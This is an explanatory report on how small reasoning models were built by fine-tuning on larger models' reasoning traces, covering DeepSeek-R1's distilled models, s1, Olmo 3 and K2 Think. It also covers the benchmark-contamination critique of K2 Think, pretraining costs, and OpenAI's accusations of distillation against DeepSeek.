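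*ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explore and check more than their base models. This can help on a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, but hurt on a set of mathematics problems where the base model was already doing well. Models distilled from R1 also wrote answers about as long as R1's, but Hu and colleagues found that they were worse than before distillation at saving effort for problems that people find hard. They used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary models, on both easy and difficult tasks.

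## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and s1: copying step-by-step reasoning

DeepSeek itself made the best-known models distilled from R1. In January 2025, alongside R1, it released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's written reasoning. The best of them at mathematics solved 73% of the AIME 2024 problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9%. At about the same time, a group centred on Stanford produced s1, which solved half of those problems after 26 minutes of training on 1,000 examples from a Google model.

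A change in style cannot explain gains this large in a mathematics competition, but researchers disagree about how much of the ability came from the teachers and how much from the base models.

### What a reasoning trace adds to an answer

One of DeepSeek's training examples asks for the only whole number $n$ at which the minimum of a certain sum of square roots is also a whole number. A student model that sees only the answer, 12, learns almost nothing it can use on another problem, but it can reuse every step in the reasoning trace. There, the model treats each square root as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle, so the sum becomes the length of a path. This reduces the question to finding whole numbers with $m^2 - n^4 = 289$. The model then factorizes 289, gets $n = 12$ and checks it in the formula.

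When a developer trains on traces, the loss covers the trace $r$ as well as the answer $y$ to a question $x$, as in the objective given in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026). The chain rule of probability splits it into two parts:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. The reasoning trace runs to thousands of tokens, and the student model learns a little from each. Many are filler that the student would have predicted anyway, but the trace still gives it far more to learn from than the answer alone.

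Traces also teach a student to do more work before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 and GPT-4o on 366 competition problems from 2024. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. Letting GPT-4o try each AIME problem 64 times and taking its most common answer raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model that writes a long trace can notice a mistake and go back, but separate attempts cannot build on one another.

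People seldom write down this kind of reasoning. Guo and colleagues note that human solutions tend to leave out reflection and checking, which makes them worse training material than they look. Researchers had trained small models on a larger model's reasoning since at least 2022, when *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* showed that it worked in limited domains, but those traces were short. According to *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), the opportunity to train on long traces came when Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 began showing theirs to users.

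### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned to reason mainly through RL. After the first round of RL, DeepSeek's researchers had the model answer a large set of questions several times each and kept only the correct responses. They also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples. They added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, some of which came from data they had used for an earlier model.

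The exact total was 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in code. They averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all, more than 400 times Lambert's estimate for Alpaca's data. DeepSeek used the collection in R1's own training and then fine-tuned the six smaller models on it for two or three passes. It did not apply RL to the smaller models, although its researchers expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

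| Model | Base model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (easier maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, 14B | Qwen2.5 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
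| Student, 32B | Qwen2.5 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70B | Llama 3.3 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself, 671B | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student, with only 1.5 billion parameters, easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but was far behind it in science and programming. It probably learned a way to work through mathematical problems without the broad knowledge that the science questions require. All six students trained on the same examples, so the differences between them come mostly from the base models. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, since the 32B student, built on Alibaba's Qwen, scored slightly higher on AIME than the 70B student, built on Meta's Llama, although the 70B student did better in science.

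### Reinforcement learning alone on the same base

DeepSeek also tried to get the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to the same level without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of RL on math, code and science problems. The resulting model solved 47.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on R1's outputs. The student also led by 7 points in science and 17 in programming. The RL run did work, since it produced a model about as good as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size.

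The gap probably exists because the teacher has already done the searching, which is also Thinking Machines' explanation for why distillation takes so little compute. R1 had also searched with a base model about twenty times as large. DeepSeek's early RL experiments with even smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME results, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a similar advantage for distillation with only a small number of examples. The distilled model tried more alternative approaches and commented more on its own progress than the model trained only with RL.

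The 47% does not establish a limit on RL at this size. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which other researchers had trained with a newer RL method. The RL-trained model did better on easier mathematics tests, averaging 93.6%. Scores that close to the maximum do not show which model would do better on harder problems, but they suggest that the result of DeepSeek's comparison depended partly on its RL recipe.

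For a developer with a good base model and no experience of RL, DeepSeek's result is still a strong argument for copying. But copying does not help anyone surpass the teacher model. Guo and his co-workers conclude that further advances may require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

### How s1 got by with 1,000 examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a good reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMATH, a public set of mathematical problems, and the rest included old AIME exams, science olympiads and standardized tests in law and logic. They also contributed 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability and 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms ask in interviews. They sent every question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking through its API and saved the reasoning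 trace and the answer.

The researchers then removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models attempted these, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked their answers. The researchers dropped every question that either Qwen model got right, leaving 24,496 difficult ones, which Claude sorted by subject. They took 384 questions from sources they trusted, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 in total across 50 subjects.

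Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about 7 GPU-hours. The researchers also made the finished model reason for longer, using a technique they call budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added word, it reread the question and counted three. The technique can also cut reasoning short.

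| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, forced to think longer | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0 | – | – |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| R1's 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Training raised the number solved from 8 to 15, and forcing the model to continue by adding "Wait" raised it by two more. Beyond a few "Waits", the scores levelled off and the model sometimes fell into a loop. Muennighoff and his co-workers emphasize that s1 beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, in competition mathematics. In graduate-level science, s1 was almost 14 points behind.

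They also trained the same model on other selections from their data, to see whether the careful choice had mattered.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

A fourth selection, the 1,000 questions with the longest traces, did well in science but worse overall. Selection evidently helped, but the comparison with the full collection is less conclusive. AIME has only 30 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full collection, so it might be a good deal better. Training on it took much more compute, at 394 GPU-hours.

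Like Alpaca's $600, s1's 26 minutes of training covers only the last step. The researchers used the length of the traces to choose their 1,000 questions, so they first needed Gemini's traces for the whole collection. They also needed two existing models to test the questions' difficulty and a third to mark the results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the follow-up, s1.1, used R1's traces instead of Gemini's. The share of correct answers in the training set rose from 53.6% to 63.0%, and the model was better.

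### Did the examples teach reasoning or draw it out?

Almost half of the answers that s1 learned from were wrong, which makes it unlikely that the examples taught it mathematics. Muennighoff and his colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to a lot of reasoning, and that their thousand examples only activated the ability. The Berkeley group similarly argued in 2023 that fine-tuning mainly draws on what a base model already knows.

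In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on deliberately damaged reasoning traces. Using incorrect solutions, or deleting the words that typically mark reasoning, made little difference. Successful training depended instead on the structure of the traces, including their reflection and backtracking. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found that 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, too few to contain much mathematics, were enough to turn the base version of Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model.

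Another result from the same experiment points the other way. Traces written by human annotators and by ordinary language models did not work as well, even after several rounds of editing. If the model already had the ability and needed only a prompt to reason at length, a careful person should have been able to provide one. A reasoning model's traces apparently contain something useful that nobody has managed to write by hand.

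One way to test for hidden ability is to give a model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If fine-tuning only makes a model more reliable, the base model should catch up when both get enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applies this test to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model never caught up with R1's 7B student, so the student had apparently learned to solve problems that the base model could not. A version of the base model trained with RL showed no such gain, though *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer and more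 careful RL did extend what a model could solve. The test is also imperfect for AIME, where 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right number.

The amount of data matters too, at least for smaller student models. Guha and his co-workers fine-tuned 7B models on successive versions of their public dataset. The score on AIME 2025 was 12.7% with 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000 and 38.7% with a million. They also improved the questions between versions, but scores still rose with the amount of data when they kept the recipe fixed and went from 316 examples to 31,600. If a thousand examples were enough to bring out everything a model could do, adding more should not have raised the scores. Perhaps a 7B model has more left to learn than the 32B model behind s1.

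*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings by separating a teacher's knowledge from its habits of reasoning. It compares a 1.5B base model, a model of the same size distilled from R1, and a third model trained in a way meant to pass on reasoning patterns but no new knowledge. With 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the distilled model solved 70.0% and the base model 56.7%. The third model was more accurate than the base model on single attempts but did not solve more problems when given many. On this account, small datasets such as s1's mostly draw out ability the model already has, while R1's 800,000 examples also teach it new knowledge. This is probably the best reading of the evidence so far, although it rests on experiments with a very small model.

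*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 7B, an American open model, after supervised fine-tuning. The version trained on reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of its answers, against 1.0% for the other. But in both versions, self-correction was a much weaker sign of a right answer than drawing on the correct knowledge was. So although self-correction is the habit student models copy most visibly, it may not be the one that helps them most.

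It is also hard to establish that an ability was "already there" because Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included long reasoning traces. DeepSeek worried about this and repeated its RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before OpenAI announced o1. The model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Some ability to reason at length can therefore develop without earlier exposure to such traces, although R1's distilled model of the same size scored much higher, at 55.5%.

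### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

Guha and his co-workers ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes good training data for reasoning. They varied one step at a time, each time generating 31,600 examples and fine-tuning the same 7B Qwen model on them. Most earlier projects had used R1 as the teacher because it was the strongest open model, but models trained on the outputs of QwQ-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, scored higher. Trained on mathematics questions, they averaged 44.2% across eight tests, compared with 41.6% for those trained on R1's outputs. With programming questions, the averages were 44.2% and 42.3%.

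R1 outscored QwQ on several of the same tests, including by 9 points on one set of programming problems and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance exams. QwQ was also not the better teacher in every respect, since students that learned mathematics from R1 did better at programming than those that learned it from QwQ. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a poor teacher throughout, and its students averaged around 30%.

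Some of the other results also went against common practice:

- Discarding wrong answers brought no significant benefit.
- Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of many.
- Asking the teacher the same question 16 times was a good way to get more data.

The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, all with answers generated by QwQ-32B. The 7B model trained on it scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for R1's distilled model of the same size.

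Other researchers have found that a teacher has to suit its student. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) presents a score that combines how varied a teacher's answers are with how well they match the student. Choosing teachers by this score improved students' results on school mathematics by 7% compared with choosing the best-performing teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that, for five students, choosing a teacher by a measure of fit came close to finding the best one available and worked better than choosing the largest. Very small students have particular trouble with long traces. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5B model fine-tuned on R1's traces came from getting stuck in repetition.

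Weak teachers are not generally better, however. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), strong teachers usually suited the more capable students, while smaller students sometimes learned more from a weaker model. The stage of training also matters. The French company Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that its small models learned more from its smaller teacher in pretraining, but more from the larger one in post-training. Access to the best closed model may therefore be worth less to a would-be copier than it seems, and finding the right teacher takes a lot of experiments, which Guha and his co-workers describe as too expensive for many researchers.

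### From copied traces to today's open models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a well-organized team led by the Allen Institute for AI went beyond copying. The team published its data as well as its models. For the 32B reasoning model, it collected about 2.25 million prompts and answers. QwQ-32B wrote most of the solutions in mathematics and code, and R1 wrote answers for general conversation and safety. The team removed examples that mentioned other developers, as well as reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values. This filtering suggests that a student can pick up a good deal from its teacher that its developer doesn't want.

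Fine-tuning Olmo further on traces from Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger model, made its performance worse. The same outputs did help when the team paired each one with an answer from a tiny Qwen3 model and trained Olmo to prefer the better of the two. The team then applied RL, and later continued it for another three weeks.

| 32B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Exact instructions (IFBench) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
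|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after training on traces | 73.5 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 37.0 | 85.3 |
| After learning from pairs | 76.0 | 70.7 | 74.5 | 34.4 | 85.2 |
| After RL | 76.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 47.6 | 85.4 |
| After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) | 80.6 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 86.4 |
| R1's student | 70.3 | 56.3 | 69.4 | 23.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 | 80.8 | 70.9 | 88.3 | 37.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.3 | 78.8 | 96.1 | 55.1 | 90.1 |

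Training on reasoning traces alone brought Olmo 3 to 66.2% on AIME 2025, ten points above the model distilled from R1. The later training stages added another twelve points and nearly doubled its score for following exact instructions, but hardly changed its knowledge.

Open models have improved since early 2025. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) showed Qwen3-32B ahead of QwQ-32B on 17 of 23 tests that May, and the best open 32B models in the table match or beat R1's 79.8% on AIME 2024. Developers of open models have since turned to agent tasks, in which a model has to carry out a job over many steps. The 7B model distilled from R1 averages only 0.5% on these tasks in the comparison in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), from the successor to the OpenThoughts project. Several open 32B models trained for such tasks average between 11% and 35%, so models of this size also still have much room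 to improve.

### What the small teams did not build

The ten s1 researchers started from a 32B model that Alibaba had already pretrained and instruction-tuned, and that could already solve 8 of the 30 AIME problems. Google had trained the teacher model. The researchers contributed the choice of questions, a short training run and the "Wait" trick. Whether their training taught s1 to reason or drew out an ability it already had, that ability came from Google's model or Alibaba's.

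DeepSeek's distilled models are a different case because DeepSeek was already a capable developer. It had pretrained a 671-billion-parameter model and run large-scale RL on it before it had any reasoning traces to share, although OpenAI accuses it of having copied from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek built the distilled models on base models from Alibaba and Meta. Anyone who downloads one gets the combined work of DeepSeek and either Alibaba or Meta without having to reproduce it, but doesn't learn how to make the next model.

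Olmo 3's developers trained their own 32B base model, so their figures give an idea of what the missing part costs. The main run took 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, and about 47 of those days went into the base model. The team puts the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. The first phase of pretraining alone used roughly 977,000 GPU-hours, about 140,000 times as many as s1's fine-tuning, which would have cost $14 at the same price.

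Even the figure of $2.75 million leaves out the research. About 30 core contributors worked on Olmo 3, and they developed the recipe on smaller models before the 56 days began. They spent 10% to 20% of the computing for that work on evaluation. During post-training, they tried several settings at each stage. An unstable cluster stretched one stage over several days, and similar problems delayed the first RL run by at least a day. The longer run that produced Olmo 3.1 took 21 days on 224 processors, and scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing power.

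## K2 Think: a state-backed newcomer's reasoning model

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the local technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) announced that it outperformed flagship reasoning models twenty times its size. The university was five years old, and the MBZUAI institute that built the model had existed for four months. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon found that K2 Think's training data included many of the questions used to test it.

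Unlike the Alpaca and s1 teams, MBZUAI later released its own large base model. The case therefore shows what one organization could do with another developer's base model and what it needed to build a replacement.

### What K2 Think borrowed

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from Qwen2.5-32B, the Alibaba base model that DeepSeek had used for its 32B student. The developers fine-tuned it on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of reasoning traces on mathematics, code, science and general chat. The traces came from AM-Thinking-v1, which another team had also built from Qwen2.5-32B. The K2 Think developers therefore got their base model and training examples free, without sending any requests to a closed service.

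The fine-tuned model solved 79.3% of AIME 2024 and 72.1% of AIME 2025, and most of the improvement came in the first half of a pass through the data. The team then applied RL using Guru, its own collection of about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields. For comparison, it ran the same RL on the original Qwen model, whose AIME 2024 score improved by nearly 40%, against 5% for the fine-tuned model, but still finished well behind. Cheng and colleagues suspect that RL added less to the fine-tuned model because heavy fine-tuning on traces makes a model less able to explore other ways of reasoning.

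The last gains came from extra computation at answering time. A separate language model first reads the question and writes a short plan. K2 Think then answers three times, and another model compares the answers in pairs and keeps the best.

| Version of K2 Think | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on traces | 79.3 | 72.1 | – | – |
| After RL | 86.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 56.7 |
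| With a plan and the best of three answers | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 |

HMMT is a competition run by Harvard and MIT students, and Omni-MATH-HARD is a set of 173 olympiad problems. Most of the final improvement came from choosing among three answers. Cheng and colleagues report that planning also made each answer up to 12% shorter, but the system has to write three of them. On the olympiad problems, the three answers total about 90,000 tokens per question, compared with about 25,000 for DeepSeek V3.1.

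### The claim to match larger models

The claim rested mainly on each model's share of correct answers across all 263 questions in the four mathematics tests. In the table below, the second column gives the average score on the three competitions, and the total for K2 Think's single attempts is calculated from the scores its developers published for that version.

| Model | Parameters | AIME and HMMT, average | Omni-MATH-HARD | All 263 questions |
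|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 32B | 81.9 | 60.7 | 68.0 |
| K2 Think, single attempts | 32B | 76.8 | 56.7 | 63.6 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | 32B | 79.0 | 58.9 | 65.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 85.4 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671B | 86.0 | 53.2 | 64.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | not published | 92.9 | 73.6 | 80.2 |

The full system scored higher overall than DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two of the strongest open models at the time. But it trailed both in the competitions, and its lead came entirely from Omni-MATH-HARD, which supplies two-thirds of the questions. With one attempt per question, as the other models had, K2 Think scored below both of them and below another 32B model.

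The ETH Zurich group runs MathArena, the test suite from which K2 Think's developers took the HMMT problems. In *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025), the group reported that at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH-HARD questions and about 22% of the LiveCodeBench programming problems were also in K2 Think's training data. The people who made the reasoning traces had removed programming problems from after a cut-off date, but K2 Think's developers tested the model on problems from a period that began before that date.

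This kind of overlap is called contamination. A model trained on a test question may have memorised the solution, so its score no longer shows how well it would do on a new problem. Developers who train on a teacher's outputs are particularly at risk because they usually collect questions from public problem sets, as benchmark writers do. If a test question gets into the training data, the student is trained on it with a complete worked solution. In RL, it may attempt the question repeatedly until it gets the right answer. The resulting score then looks like reasoning ability acquired from the teacher.

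Nobody can tell from the overlap alone how much it raised K2 Think's score. Let $c$ be the share of test questions that were in the training data, and $s_{\text{seen}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ the model's accuracy on those questions and on the others. The overall score is

$$S = c\,s_{\text{seen}} + (1-c)\,s_{\text{new}}$$

Here $c$ is 87/173, or about 0.50, and $S$ is 60.7%. If K2 Think solved 70% of the questions it had seen, it solved only 51% of the new ones. Using 51% for the whole set would lower its total from 68.0 to about 62, below both of the larger open models. DeepSeek V3.1 was almost ten points ahead of K2 Think on HMMT but more than seven behind on Omni-MATH-HARD, which fits this explanation. It doesn't prove it, because the two tests differ in other ways and the rival models may have seen some of the same public problems.

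The ETH group also complained that the comparisons were uneven. K2 Think had three attempts and help from unnamed outside models, while its rivals had one attempt and no help. The group also objected that the developers had run GPT-OSS at medium effort and used an outdated version of Qwen3. It tested K2 Think without the outside help and judged it competent but weaker than claimed.

MBZUAI's own later measurements support part of this. In December 2025 it published *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on its next model, with new scores for many of the same rivals. DeepSeek V3.1 scored almost exactly the same as in September. GPT-OSS-120B, now tested at high effort, rose from 81.9% to 88.3% on HMMT. The September report had listed Qwen3 at 61.9%, but the July 2025 version of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, already available when K2 Think came out, scored 84.2%.

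The K2 Think report also wrongly describes K2 Think as significantly better at programming than GPT-OSS-20B, with 64.0% against 42.2%. In the report's own results table, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.2%, and the 42.2% belongs to a different model.

The developers came closest to replying in January 2026, when MBZUAI announced the successor model in *K2 Think V2* (2026). They do not mention the ETH group, but they write that they have filtered Guru to remove questions from the main benchmarks. Omni-MATH-HARD is not among the benchmarks they name.

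### Contamination in a borrowed base

A developer who builds on someone else's base model can also inherit its contamination. The MBZUAI researchers checked for this by giving several base models the opening sentences of AIME questions and counting how often the models reproduced the next sentence word for word.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.0% | 23.4% |
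| Olmo 3 32B | 37.8% | 14.5% |
| K2-V2 | 23.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.8% | 9.9% |

A model can produce some of these matches without having seen the question, because AIME questions tend to end with a stock sentence asking for a single number. Such guesses must explain most of Qwen's 23% for 2025, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before that competition took place. The gap of almost 19 points between Qwen's results for the two years is stronger evidence of memorization. A model that remembers a question may still not know its answer, and Qwen2.5-72B solves few AIME problems unaided. Still, s1 and most of R1's students started from Qwen2.5 models, so their results on AIME 2025 are safer evidence than those on AIME 2024.

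### Training its own base

K2 Think's developers built on Qwen even though they could pretrain a model themselves. MBZUAI had released a 65-billion-parameter base model, K2-65B, in 2024, along with models for Arabic, Hindi and Kazakh. Its researchers had also helped to build Vicuna. According to Cheng and colleagues, the developers chose a 32B model because they could experiment on it quickly, and Qwen2.5 because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning. They wanted to work out a training recipe that they could later apply to the university's own models.

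K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters, came three months after K2 Think. Preparing a model of that size takes longer than three months, so most of the work must have been under way before K2 Think's success. The researchers started with 48.8 billion documents, mostly web pages, and removed duplicates and low-quality text. They then pretrained the model on about 12 trillion tokens using Nvidia H200 processors. Each group of 8 processors handled 3 of the 1,200 sequences in a batch, which implies about 3,200 processors in total.

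A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (12.25\times10^{12}) \approx 5\times10^{24}$$

At 40% of the processors' peak speed, which is fairly optimistic, this takes about 3.6 million GPU-hours, or seven weeks on 3,200 processors. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Olmo 3's developers assumed, it would cost roughly $7 million, excluding failed runs, staff and the later stages.

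The team also needed people and software to keep the run going. Its monitoring program alerted staff to sudden jumps in the training error and, when a jump lasted too long, restarted training from an earlier copy of the model, as happened around step 464,000 of 1.25 million. For the next stage, the team wrote its own training software because the standard package did not yet handle very long texts well enough.

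*K2-V2* lists 38 contributors, 20 of whom had also worked on K2 Think. Olmo 3 had a similar number, with about 30 core contributors, which suggests that a fairly small group can pretrain a respectable model if it has enough processors and already knows how.

### Still learning from other models

MBZUAI trained its own base model, K2-V2, but still depended on other developers' models. After pretraining, K2-V2 solved none of the AIME 2025 problems. The researchers then collected more than 250 million mathematical problems, had Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B write solutions, and added traces from DeepSeek's R1. With this material in the training data, K2-V2's score rose to 53.2% by the third of four mid-training stages, then fell to 46.9% in the last, which focused on very long texts. GPT-OSS also wrote most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the team had to filter out reasoning that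 included statements about answering as ChatGPT.

All of these teachers are open-weight models. The researchers removed math examples that closed commercial models had generated, to ensure they were allowed to train on the rest. A newcomer in 2025 could therefore learn from an OpenAI model without secretly collecting its answers.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
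|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 after fine-tuning, 70B | 80.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a teacher | 87.9 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, a teacher | 74.2 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, for comparison | 15.2 | 9.8 | 50.5 | 36.7 |

K2-V2 reached these scores without RL and with one attempt per question. It scored higher in the two competitions than K2 Think did on single attempts, though it has more than twice as many parameters. It outscored one of its teacher models in mathematics but remained well behind the stronger one.

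The base model was weaker than these results suggest. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, K2-V2 scored 75.2% after mid-training, while Qwen2.5-72B, by then more than a year old, scored 86.1%. Training on other models' traces made K2-V2 good at mathematics, but it didn't make up for whatever Alibaba did better in pretraining Qwen.

In January 2026 the institute applied RL to K2-V2 for about 250 training steps, in two stages, and released the result as K2 Think V2. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis scored it four points above K2-V2 on its general index. The model's hallucination rate fell from 89% to 52%, and its score for reasoning over long texts rose from 33% to 53%. MBZUAI called the model "fully sovereign" because the institute had controlled every stage and used only data it had curated. This reasonably describes who ran the training, but models from OpenAI, Alibaba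 and DeepSeek had generated much of that data.

### Staff, money and the third generation

K2 Think came from a well-organized institution. MBZUAI and G42 presented it as a joint project, and G42's chief executive sits on both the university's board and an Abu Dhabi state council on technology. Microsoft also backs G42, according to Storyboard18's *MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a low-cost reasoning model* (2025). The American chip company Cerebras ran the finished model on its own hardware at about 2,000 tokens a second, ten times the usual speed. By September 2026 the institute had offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to MBZUAI's (2026) launch announcement for the next generation, K2 Horizon. The announcement doesn't give a budget or headcount.

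The institute itself trained K2 Horizon, a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) states that three of the models take their number of layers and their width from Alibaba's Qwen3. On tasks that require a model to act over many steps, the developers say the largest model equals or beats open models up to 2.6 times its size and is competitive with closed frontier models. That claim is much stronger than the evidence for their smaller models would suggest. In *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, they report that an early version of the 32B model scored 36.6% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, while Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.8%. The gap was narrower in graduate-level science, at 82.3% against 90.5%.

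K2 Think came close to the best open models in competition mathematics within four months of the institute's founding, using a free base model and free traces. A year later, with its own base models, thousands of processors and an experienced team, the institute still trailed Alibaba on most of the tests for which it published results for a model of that size. Even without the contaminated tests, K2 Think's result would have been a poor measure of the institute's progress as a developer, because so much of the model's ability came from Alibaba.

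## DeepSeek, Moonshot and the charge of copying OpenAI

OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of secretly copying its models, whereas MBZUAI named the models it had learned from. OpenAI first made the accusation in January 2025, repeated it in a memo to Congress in February 2026, and accused a second Chinese company, Moonshot AI, that September. It has not published most of its evidence. DeepSeek has published a detailed account of how it trained R1. If the account is accurate, DeepSeek did not need to copy the reasoning of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, to match o1 in competition mathematics. It may still have used OpenAI's answers for other purposes.

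### January 2025

Shortly after R1 came out, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, that Chinese companies and others were "constantly trying to distill" the leading American models. OpenAI and Microsoft had together identified such attempts and cut off the accounts. The quoted statement does not mention DeepSeek, and when Nolan asked for evidence against it, OpenAI declined to give details and Microsoft did not immediately reply.

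David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe any of it.

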